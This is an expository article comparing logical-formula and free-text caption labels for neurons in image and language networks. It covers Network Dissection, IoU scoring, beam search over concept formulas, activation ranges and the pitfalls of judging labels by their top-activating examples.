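# Labelling neurons with captions or with logical formulas

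## What a neuron label is and what it claims

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, each of which turns the previous layer's outputs into a single number. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and engineers don't assign roles to the units. Even so, researchers keep finding units in trained networks that respond to things people have words for. For example, one unit in a network that sorts photographs of places responds to table lamps, and one in a network that sorts objects responds to bicycle wheels. A neuron label is a short text that states what a unit responds to. Researchers hope to use labels to find biases, check safety and edit a model's behaviour. They have automated the labelling because a large network has too many units to inspect by hand.

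Most automatic labels for neurons in image networks are either formulas or captions. A formula combines concepts from a fixed list with AND, OR and NOT, while a caption is free text generated by a learned model. Both developed from a simpler method that gave each neuron a single word.

### Neurons, masks and overlap

A neuron (many papers write "unit") is one scalar output of a network layer. In image networks it is usually one channel of a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides small learned filters across the image, and each filter yields one value at every position. The grid of values from one filter is the neuron's activation map, and the neuron "fires" where the value is high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) extends the term to any scalar function of the input, so a weighted combination of several neurons can also be labelled.

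To find out when a neuron fires, researchers run a fixed collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the network and record the activations. If the labels come from a list of concepts, the dataset must also be annotated with those concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged five existing image collections into one such dataset, Broden. Its annotations cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. They can overlap, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The set of locations annotated with a given concept is called the concept mask.

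Activations are continuous and concept masks are yes-or-no, so the activations need a cut-off. Network Dissection sets a separate threshold for each neuron, at the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the coarse activation map to the resolution of the annotations and keeps the locations above the threshold. These form the activation mask. The match between neuron *n* and concept *C* is then their intersection over union (IoU):

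$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\sum_x |M_n(x) \cap C(x)|}{\sum_x |M_n(x) \cup C(x)|}$$

Here *M<sub>n</sub>(x)* and *C(x)* are the activation mask and the concept mask on image *x*, and the bars denote the number of locations. An IoU of 1 means the masks coincide everywhere, and 0 means they do not overlap.

### Why one word was too little

Network Dissection computes the IoU of every neuron with every concept and labels each neuron with the concept that scores highest. It counts the neuron as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the label still includes only the one with the highest IoU.

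People found many of these labels reasonable. Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 image patches that strongly activated each neuron of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and asked whether the label described most of them. The comparison covered only neurons for which raters had accepted an earlier, human-written label. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that neurons detect there.

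Still, 0.04 is a low threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the showcase neurons in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only 0.30, and that in the most interpretable network few neurons pass 0.04 with any concept. The scores are low partly because a neuron's mask and the concept can cover areas of different sizes. If the mask covers 0.5% of all locations and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when the neuron fires only on the concept. A neuron with a low IoU can also be a useful detector, because IoU measures how well its mask matches the object's outline, not just whether it responds when the object is present. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron whose IoU with "airplane" was 0.09. A simple threshold on its peak activation separated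 pictures of aeroplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

A worse problem is that a single word can be too narrow to describe what a neuron responds to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Network Dissection labels one of them "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the neuron fires on sports fields in general. A label that joins eight kinds of court and pitch with OR, then excludes football fields and railings, has an IoU of 0.17. Across the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for labels with one concept to 0.099 for labels with up to ten. Different neurons can also get the same one-word label. Fifteen neurons in that layer were labelled "pool table", which is unlikely to describe each of them fully.

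No single word describes a polysemantic neuron, which fires for several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle feature that cats and cars share and did not find one. Images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random neurons and their ten-concept labels by hand, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts while 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones.

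### A formula and a caption

The most direct fix is to use a logical formula as the label. Each concept already has a mask, so the logical operators can act on masks. OR merges two masks, AND keeps their overlap, and NOT takes the complement. The formula therefore has its own mask, and the same equation as before gives its IoU with the neuron. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) formally defines the aim as finding the admissible formula of at most *n* concepts that best matches the neuron's activations. In practice, a search program builds formulas one concept at a time. For one neuron in the scene classifier, Mu and Andreas obtained "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This label covers locations annotated as water or river but not as blue, a set that no single Broden concept closely matches.

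Captions can describe a neuron without relying on a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduces MILAN, which captions a neuron using its exemplar set, the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. A model trained on people's descriptions of such sets writes a phrase for what the regions have in common. One of its captions is "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Broden has annotations for objects, parts and colours but not for an object's upper edge, so no combination of its concepts with AND, OR and NOT expresses this directly.

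### Three things a label may be taken to claim

The labels "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" contain no verb, so readers have to supply one, and different readers choose differently. The label "dog" may mean that the neuron fires on dogs, that it fires only on dogs, or that the network uses it to deal with dogs. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

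A toy case from Oikarinen and colleagues separates the claims about firing. The probing dataset has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Precision is the share of pictures with the labelled concept on which the neuron fires, so it tests whether the neuron fires on these things. Recall is the share of the neuron's active pictures that show the concept, so it tests whether the neuron fires on nothing else. (The names seem the wrong way round until one treats the label as the prediction and the neuron's firing as the truth.)

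| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The label "dog" is too narrow for a neuron that also fires on a cat, and "animal" is too broad if the neuron doesn't fire on half the animals. In a common check on labels, people look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, the share of those images that the label covers, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

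Real labels can fail on both counts at once. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested captions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. One neuron captioned "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired within a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

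Observing when a neuron fires cannot show whether the network uses it, because later layers may ignore the information it carries. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish the concepts a model encodes from those it uses. Testing use requires intervening on the neuron. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this by ablation, which sets a neuron's output to zero. They looked for the neurons whose removal most damaged a scene classifier's ability to recognise ski resorts. Removing the four most important of the layer's 512 neurons cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Network Dissection had matched those four to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The drop in accuracy shows that the neurons matter for recognising ski resorts, but not what they contribute. The labels make it plausible, but do not prove, that they contribute by detecting snow and mountains.

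Olah and colleagues also draw evidence from the connections between neurons. Their curve detectors feed into later neurons that respond to circles and spirals, as one would expect of neurons that detect curves. Mu and Andreas, who label neurons with logical formulas, claim less for their labels. They warn against treating a label as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, or a missing label as proof that it does not.

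### Accuracy, faithfulness and readability

How formulas compare with captions depends on whether one judges them by accuracy, faithfulness or readability. Accuracy is how well the label predicts where the neuron does and does not fire. Faithfulness is whether the label is true of the neuron itself, and not only of the examples or vocabulary used to make it. Readability is whether a person can tell from the label what it covers. Researchers do not distinguish these terms very carefully, and sometimes use "faithful" to mean only "accurate on a test set".

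Mu and Andreas report a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three things have vertical rails, which the neuron seems to detect, but the Broden dataset has no annotation for rails. The formula may be the most accurate one that Broden allows, yet it is misleading as an account of the neuron. Each word is easy to read, but the reader has to guess what the three things have in common. The formula would also presumably fail to predict that the neuron responds to a picket fence.

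Captions can fail in the opposite way, by being clear but wrong. MILAN labelled one neuron "Noodle dishes", while a human annotator had described it as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". A fluent caption can also be less definite than it looks. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers the question mark, and they find the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 captions. They prefer a medium with exact rules of interpretation, such as a programming language.

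A formula is grounded in annotated data, has an exact meaning on that data, and comes with an explicit score. Mu and Andreas contrast this with explanations from black-box language models, which can be error-prone and hard to interpret themselves. But annotation is expensive, and a concept that nobody annotated cannot appear in any formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, try to reduce this expense by having a segmentation model draw the masks, but the user still has to name the concepts.

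The case for captions starts from the same gap. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* argues that a fixed list of concepts cannot reveal unexpected behaviour. It gives the example of a neuron for splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent among the concepts that Network Dissection and the formula search use. Captions can also express position and relation, as in "the area on top of the line". The paper acknowledges that its captions are partial and may be noisy, because they depend on a small set of strongly activating images and on a second learned model that may perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

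Captions and formulas are hard to compare using the same score, because only a formula comes with a mask. To compute an IoU for a caption such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", a person or another model first has to decide where the phrase applies in each image. Any mistakes in those decisions affect the caption's score.

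## Choosing which activations the label must explain

A formula and a caption for the same neuron are usually based on different data. The neuron has an activation value at every position of every image in the probing dataset, and both methods discard most of these values before searching for a label. The two labels may therefore differ because the methods kept different activations, rather than because one uses logic and the other uses language.

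### What each method keeps

Mu and Andreas use Network Dissection's threshold, so their formulas have to match the top 0.5% of positions, which can come from any number of images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* defines the exemplar set as every input that takes the neuron above a threshold. Nobody can run every possible image patch through a network, so MILAN uses only 15 images and highlights the regions in them above the neuron's 99th percentile. For a single position, this threshold is slightly looser than Mu and Andreas's, but the choice of images is much stricter, since 15 images make up 0.03% of the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

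Neither method has to account for weaker activations. If a neuron responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another, its label will probably mention only the first.

MILAN's selection also leaves out the images on which the neuron does not fire. The formula search uses them, because a concept's IoU drops when the concept appears where the neuron does not fire. The "NOT blue" in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" can only come from blue water that did not activate the neuron. The captioner receives the unhighlighted parts of its 15 images, but no counterexamples from other images. The MILAN paper describes a neuron that fires on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Fifteen pictures of animals on grass fit both that description and "grass", and only pictures of grass without animals can show which label is right.

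### How much the top activations leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on a network occurs on the images that activate it most. They ablated the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss (the error that training minimises) changed on each ImageNet validation image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's mean activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest-ranked image.

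| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images has about nine times the effect on the loss of an average image, but together they account for only 0.26% of the total effect. The effect is more concentrated in the last group of layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer. These totals add up absolute changes, so they include many small shifts in the loss that may mean little. Even so, the top 15 images are weak evidence for claims about what a neuron does in the network.

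A neuron's weaker activations can also represent different concepts from its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most to snow and skiing, but at lower activations many of the images show dogs. Labels based on its top images mention only the snow. Another neuron responds to birds at all activation levels, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng therefore use no threshold. They label a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fit the weights to its whole range of activations.

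### One formula for each range

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, keep logical formulas but write several for each neuron. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the probing dataset through the network and collect all the neuron's non-zero activations.
2. Sort these values into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers nearby values around a chosen number of averages.
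3. Take the lowest and highest value in each group as the limits of a range, and build an activation mask from the locations whose values lie between them.
4. For each range, search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with that mask.

La Rosa and colleagues' method is the same as Mu and Andreas's when it uses a single range from the 0.5% threshold upwards. La Rosa and colleagues chose k-means over slices of a fixed size because a fixed cut could split the activations for one object, such as a car, between two ranges. They chose five groups because many formulas repeated when they used more.

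They applied the method to two kinds of scene classifier, ResNet18 and DenseNet161. The layer they studied in ResNet18 ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but the layer in DenseNet161 does not end in one.

| Range | ResNet18: mean IoU | ResNet18: default formulas | DenseNet161: mean IoU | DenseNet161: default formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
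| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

The "default formulas" are mostly lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur across neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they found such formulas in every range and concluded that the search defaults to them when the activations are random. The least informative formulas therefore have the highest IoU in each network, presumably because a mask that covers much of an image overlaps well with colours that also cover much of it. In DenseNet161, the default formulas appear in the middle range, because the activations can be negative and the values near zero lie there.

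These formulas also inflate the method's average score. In ResNet18, the mean IoU over all five ranges is 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method at the same formula length, but the IoU for the highest range alone is only 0.09.

Something similar seems to have happened in Mu and Andreas's own work on language. They studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. One neuron got an IoU of 0.586, far above the other examples they show. Its formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to contain none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Most pairs of sentences probably meet that condition, and Mu and Andreas say the neuron's role is unclear.

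The network can still use the activations in a range that receives a default formula. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the lowest range, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed. Masking each of the other four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions, and masking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. The lowest range therefore considerably influences the output, even though the available concepts barely describe it.

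In ResNet18, above the activation ranges that get default formulas, labels tend to become more specific as activation rises. Lower ranges match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match particular objects. Weaker activations often surround the object that stronger ones mark. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other neurons have unrelated labels in different ranges, such as one whose formulas include windmills, closets and amusement parks.

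La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% fire for unrelated concepts across their full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues use a strict standard, counting a neuron as polysemantic if even one of five formulas is unrelated. They also call their judgements subjective.

Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas of three concepts each are hard to understand, because the 15 concepts interact in complicated ways. The gain in accuracy can also be small. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used an image-and-text model to predict from each label how strongly a neuron would respond to each image. For ResNet-50, the predictions from a single three-concept formula had a correlation of 0.140 with the real activations,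 compared with 0.151 for five such formulas. This may be partly due to the vocabulary, since Broden lacks the animal species that many neurons in the late layers of an ImageNet classifier respond to.

### Why coherent top examples can mislead

A label can fit a neuron's top examples from one collection of text but not those from another. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections through BERT, an early language model, and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. People tend to trust a label when the top examples clearly have something in common,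 and anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt theirs.

Other neurons were like neuron 221, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. To find these patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators examine sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. The study also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, and their top sentences showed a pattern 82% of the time. Random directions therefore looked just as interpretable as neurons, although nobody has reason to think they are meaningful. This makes a coherent set of top examples weak evidence that a neuron represents what the examples share.

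Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar activations across the whole layer, so those at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of activation space, and the sentences at the far end of that region differ from one collection to the next. Annotators contribute to the illusion too, as some found patterns in about 90% of the sets they saw and others in fewer than 60%. The main experiment covers one layer of one language model, and the paper leaves open whether images produce the same illusion.

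Labels based on the highest activations are also easy to manipulate, according to 2023 work by Nanfack and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues, which Oikarinen and Weng cite.

### Several captions for one neuron

Captioners can cover more of a neuron's behaviour by sampling more widely and writing more than one caption. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does both for language models. It samples texts at a series of high percentiles of the neuron's activation, rather than taking only the top few. It then converts the texts into numerical representations of their meaning, groups similar ones, and uses a language model to describe the most strongly activating texts in each group. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a procedure of this kind that uses the top 1% of activations and produces five descriptions, one per group. These methods still leave out weak activations, but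 they can describe unrelated topics in separate captions.

La Rosa and colleagues group activations by strength. Whether this works better than grouping them by meaning depends on the neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined how strongly language-model neurons respond to different concepts. In most polysemantic neurons, each concept had its own typical level of activation, with limited overlap, so activation ranges can distinguish the concepts. But in at least one GPT-2 neuron, the concepts' ranges overlapped completely, so no thresholds could separate them.

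Two more methods address neurons that a single description may not fit. *DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron into subunits and describes them separately. One example neuron, from a small Gemma language model, responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Before it was split, the neuron still scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, so a high score does not rule out a mixture. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons. In one case, it replaces a broad description about items being combined, ordered or linked with a narrower one about carrying out actions in a precisely specified sequence. The narrower description is easier to test but may miss inputs that the broad one covered.

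Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that captions written from top inputs are often too specific. They asked human raters to mark where each label applied, across strong and weak activations, and compared the marks with the neurons' responses. Single-concept labels from the weighted-sum method matched the responses better than captions from two recent systems that use large language models. The researchers think this is because the weighted-sum method was the only one tested that fits the whole activation range. Two of them had developed that method. Differences in vocabulary and consistency could also have contributed to the result.

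### Checking a label beyond its top examples

The simplest check is to change the threshold and generate the label again. La Rosa and colleagues did this for 100 neurons, moving from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Colours became more common in the formulas and objects less common. A label that appears only at the strictest threshold may still be correct for those activations, but it should be reported with that restriction. Running the same search on an untrained network shows which formulas it produces even when the neurons have learned nothing.

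Weaker activations need to be examined separately. Oikarinen and Weng divide the range from zero to a neuron's maximum into eight equal bands and plot which classes appear in each. A captioner could similarly write a caption for each band. Adding images that contain the labelled concept but don't activate the neuron also helps, because the exemplar set lacks them. Weaker activations may follow a pattern even if none is visible. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people's understanding of a neuron's behaviour declined quickly below its highest activations.

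Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating any analysis on several datasets. They checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. This check is easier for captions, which need only new inputs, than for formulas, which need a second dataset annotated for the same concepts.

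## Searching for a logical formula

Once a threshold has turned a neuron's activations into a mask, the formula method searches for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the neuron's. Mu and Andreas treat this search as a form of program synthesis, in which a computer looks for a short program that reproduces a set of examples.

There are far too many formulas to try them all. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin count those that grow by one concept at a time and never use a concept twice. With *c* concepts and *o* logical operators, the number of formulas of up to *n* concepts is

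$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} o^{\,k-1}\, c\,(c-1)\cdots(c-k+1)$$

Mu and Andreas have 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, which gives about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. They use beam search instead of testing every formula, keeping a few promising formulas at each length and building only on those.

### Adding one concept at a time

The search has five steps:

1. Turn the neuron's activations into a yes-or-no mask (for images, the top 0.5% of positions).
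2. Compute the IoU of every single concept with this mask and keep the ten best.
3. Join each of the ten to every concept on the list with OR, AND and AND NOT.
4. Compute the IoU of the new formulas and again keep the ten best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to a maximum length, then return the formula with the highest IoU.

For formulas up to length three, this means scoring about 67,000 formulas rather than 12 billion. The search is still slow. When La Rosa and colleagues ran it, it scored about 40,000 formulas per neuron and took more than an hour for each neuron. At that rate, a layer of 512 neurons would take one workstation three weeks.

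An invented example shows how the score changes. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 of 1,000 locations. Water covers 80 locations, and the neuron fires at 40 of them. River covers 50 other locations, and the neuron fires at 30 of them. Of the 130 locations that are water or river, 40 are blue, and the neuron fires at only 5 of those.

| Label | Locations covered | Covered and active | Union | IoU | Recall | Precision |
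|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 80 | 40 | 140 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| water OR river | 130 | 70 | 160 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 90 | 65 | 125 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Adding "river" mostly improves recall, because the label covers 70 of the 100 active locations instead of 40. Excluding blue removes five active locations and 35 inactive ones, so recall drops a little and precision rises a lot.

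Whether a step helps depends on the score so far. Let *I* be the number of locations in both masks and *U* the number in at least one. If an OR adds *a* active and *e* inactive locations, the IoU goes from *I/U* to (*I* + *a*)/(*U* + *e*), because the active locations were in the union already. If an AND NOT removes *r* active and *s* inactive locations, it goes to (*I* − *r*)/(*U* − *s*). The IoU therefore rises under these conditions:

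$$\text{OR: } \frac{a}{e} > \frac{I}{U} \qquad\qquad \text{AND NOT: } \frac{r}{s} < \frac{I}{U}$$

In the example, the IoU is 0.29 before "river" adds 30 active and 20 inactive locations, a ratio of 1.5. The IoU is 0.44 before "blue" removes 5 active and 35 inactive locations, a ratio of 0.14. Both steps raise the IoU, because the ratio added is well above the current IoU and the ratio removed is well below it.

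The real neuron behind this example improves much less. For neuron 483 of their scene classifier, Mu and Andreas give an IoU of 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 once blue is excluded. (Elsewhere, the same paper gives the full formula an IoU of 0.13.) On their own, "blue" and "NOT blue" score 0.006 and 0.004, so the search would not select either until the formula included "water". For the same reason, the search can miss a good formula when two concepts fit a neuron only in combination. If neither is among the first ten, it never combines them.

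Keeping ten formulas at each length rather than one guards against some bad starts. The best single concept for neuron 5 is "shelf", with an IoU of 0.033, but the best three-concept formula that the search found is "slum OR toilet OR pantry", with an IoU of 0.062. A search that kept only the best formula at each length would have missed this one, because it would have built every longer formula on "shelf".

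Because each step adds a single concept to the end, the search cannot build some formulas, however long they are allowed to be. It can build "(bed AND bedroom) OR pillow", which is the label of four neurons, but not "(bed AND bedroom) OR (sink AND bathroom)", because it would have to build the second pair separately. Mu and Andreas also leave out relations such as "above" and "below".

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) introduces INVERT, which runs a similar beam search but scores formulas by AUC instead of IoU. AUC is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random input that satisfies the formula than to a random input that doesn't, so it needs no activation threshold. INVERT also rejects formulas that apply to too much or too little of the dataset, which Mu and Andreas don't do.

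### What the search found in a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas studied a ResNet-18 scene classifier trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs of places. They probed it with images from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes that forms part of Broden. ADE20K has 1,105 concepts, divided into scenes, objects, parts and colours. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, used the same collection and counted 22,210 images. After dropping very rare concepts, they had 518 objects, 468 scenes, 96 parts and 11 colours. The large number of scene concepts affects the scores because a scene annotation covers the whole image. The annotation for "bullring" includes the sky and the crowd, so a neuron that fires only on the sand cannot match it well.

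The rise in the layer's mean IoU, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, is an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas saw little improvement beyond ten concepts and used that length for the rest of their image analysis. (In their text model, scores were still rising at 30.) The averages hide large differences between neurons:

| Neuron | Best single concept | IoU, 1 concept | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 | Mu and Andreas's reading |
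|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 | bars, surfaces |
| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 | screens |
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 16 | indoor ice rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 | gyms, windmills, other |
| 106 | bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 | sports fields |

For neuron 106, the "bullring" neuron, adding "pitch" and "volleyball court" more than doubles the IoU, and most readers would guess from these concepts that the neuron responds to places where people play sport. The remaining seven concepts raise the IoU by less than the first two additions did. For neuron 0, adding seven more concepts raises the IoU by 0.001.

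Mu and Andreas manually inspected 128 neurons and sorted the 69% they judged meaningful into three groups. They illustrated these groups and the polysemantic 31% with formulas of at most three concepts "for clarity".

| Judgement | Neurons | Example | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that look alike and have related names | 50 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet | 0.16 |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | ball pit OR orchard OR bounce game | 0.12 |
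| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.15 |
| Unrelated things (polysemantic) | 40 | bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront | 0.08 |

A formula alone isn't enough to decide which group a neuron belongs to. Someone who saw only the words might well class a bakery, a bank vault and a shopfront together as business premises, and see no connection between a ball pit and an orchard. After looking at the images, Mu and Andreas judged the first three unrelated and the last two related. The 69% therefore depends on what two researchers could see in the images, using the formulas as a guide to where to look.

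Mu and Andreas also found that longer labels are more distinctive. At length one, only 42% of the assigned labels belonged to a single neuron. At length three this rose to 97%, and at length ten no two neurons shared a label. They take this as a sign that neurons are quite specialised. This is weak evidence, because with billions of formulas available, even two very similar neurons will rarely get exactly the same one. For example, three neurons in the layer have the label "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as different labels, but they are little reason to think the neurons do very different jobs.

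### Why a longer formula cannot score worse

Raising the maximum length cannot lower the best attainable IoU, because the formulas of up to ten concepts include all those of up to three, which include all the single concepts. The same is true of the best IoU that beam search finds, provided it doesn't discard shorter formulas. Makinwa and colleagues describe a search that merges the new formulas with the old ones before picking the best, and the published labels fit this description. Neuron 30 was allowed ten concepts but got six. Neuron 26 got ten terms joined by OR, but "aqueduct" and "viaduct" are each listed twice, and the repeats add nothing to the mask.

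Only the size of the 68% gain, not its direction, can therefore be evidence that neurons combine concepts. A single-concept neuron would also show a gain of zero or more, since any accidental overlap would count in the formula's favour. Mu and Andreas report that the increase is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but this adds little because the score could not have decreased.

The gain is 0.04 in absolute terms. If a neuron's mask and its label covered equal areas, 11% of each would lie inside the other at an IoU of 0.059, and 18% at 0.099. So even ten concepts leave most of the average neuron's behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, neuron errors and concepts missing from Broden could account for the rest.

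Part of the gain is also very easy to get. By the condition for OR, adding a concept to a label with an IoU of 0.059 improves the score if the neuron fires at more than about 5.6% of the locations the concept newly covers. The threshold makes every neuron fire at 0.5% of locations overall, so a loose association is enough. This probably helps explain why, as La Rosa and colleagues observe, OR joins most of the concepts in these labels.

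La Rosa and Gilpin note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that, without any limit on formula length, the estimated maximum score would approach 1 whatever the label started from. With real annotations, the score would stop rising earlier, because every formula gives the same result for two locations with identical annotations. Still, a search with enough concepts can fit a great deal that has nothing to do with what the neuron detects.

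Makinwa and colleagues object that the same score both chooses the formula and grades it. They propose grading it by Detection Accuracy instead, which is the share of images containing the labelled concept in which the neuron fires somewhere on that concept. This is precision counted over images, and it ignores how well the neuron's mask follows the concept's outline. In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula beat the single concept for 99.8% of neurons by IoU, but for only 43% by Detection Accuracy. The Detection Accuracy figure was 45% for ResNet-50, 43% for DenseNet-161 and 61% for AlexNet. When formulas could contain up to ten concepts, Detection Accuracy generally fell as IoU rose.

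Detection Accuracy is biased in the other direction, so this result doesn't show that the single words are better labels. If two concepts appear in different images, the score for "A OR B" is an average of the scores for A and B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. A label's score also doesn't drop when the label leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. When Makinwa and colleagues used Detection Accuracy to choose among the formulas in the beam, 438 of the 512 neurons ended up with a single concept. The disagreement does show that a near-unanimous win on IoU comes mostly from the metric.

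Better evidence for longer formulas would come from a measure that the search did not optimise, such as the classifier's accuracy on the images that activate each neuron. Mu and Andreas found that this accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31), and that the correlation grew with longer formulas. The extra concepts therefore seem to capture something real about the neurons. Makinwa and colleagues limited the test to images in which the neuron fires and the label applies, and the correlation between IoU and accuracy rose from 0.04 with one concept to 0.12 with three. Detection Accuracy predicted the classifier's accuracy much better, but its correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.49 as formulas got longer. The added concepts probably improve the description of many neurons, though by less than the figure of 68% suggests.

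A fairer test would run the same search on an untrained network and compare how much the IoU rises with length in each network. It is also safer to compare labels of equal length. For this reason, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), an evaluation of several labelling methods, puts one-concept labels and longer ones in separate tables.

### What a long formula asks of its reader

Most later work limits formulas to three concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin say that long explanations "would not aid user understanding", and Mu and Andreas's choice of short examples suggests the same. A disjunction is hard to read because each OR adds another possibility without showing how it relates to the others. The reader of a ten-concept formula has to picture ten things, look for a common theme and decide which don't fit it.

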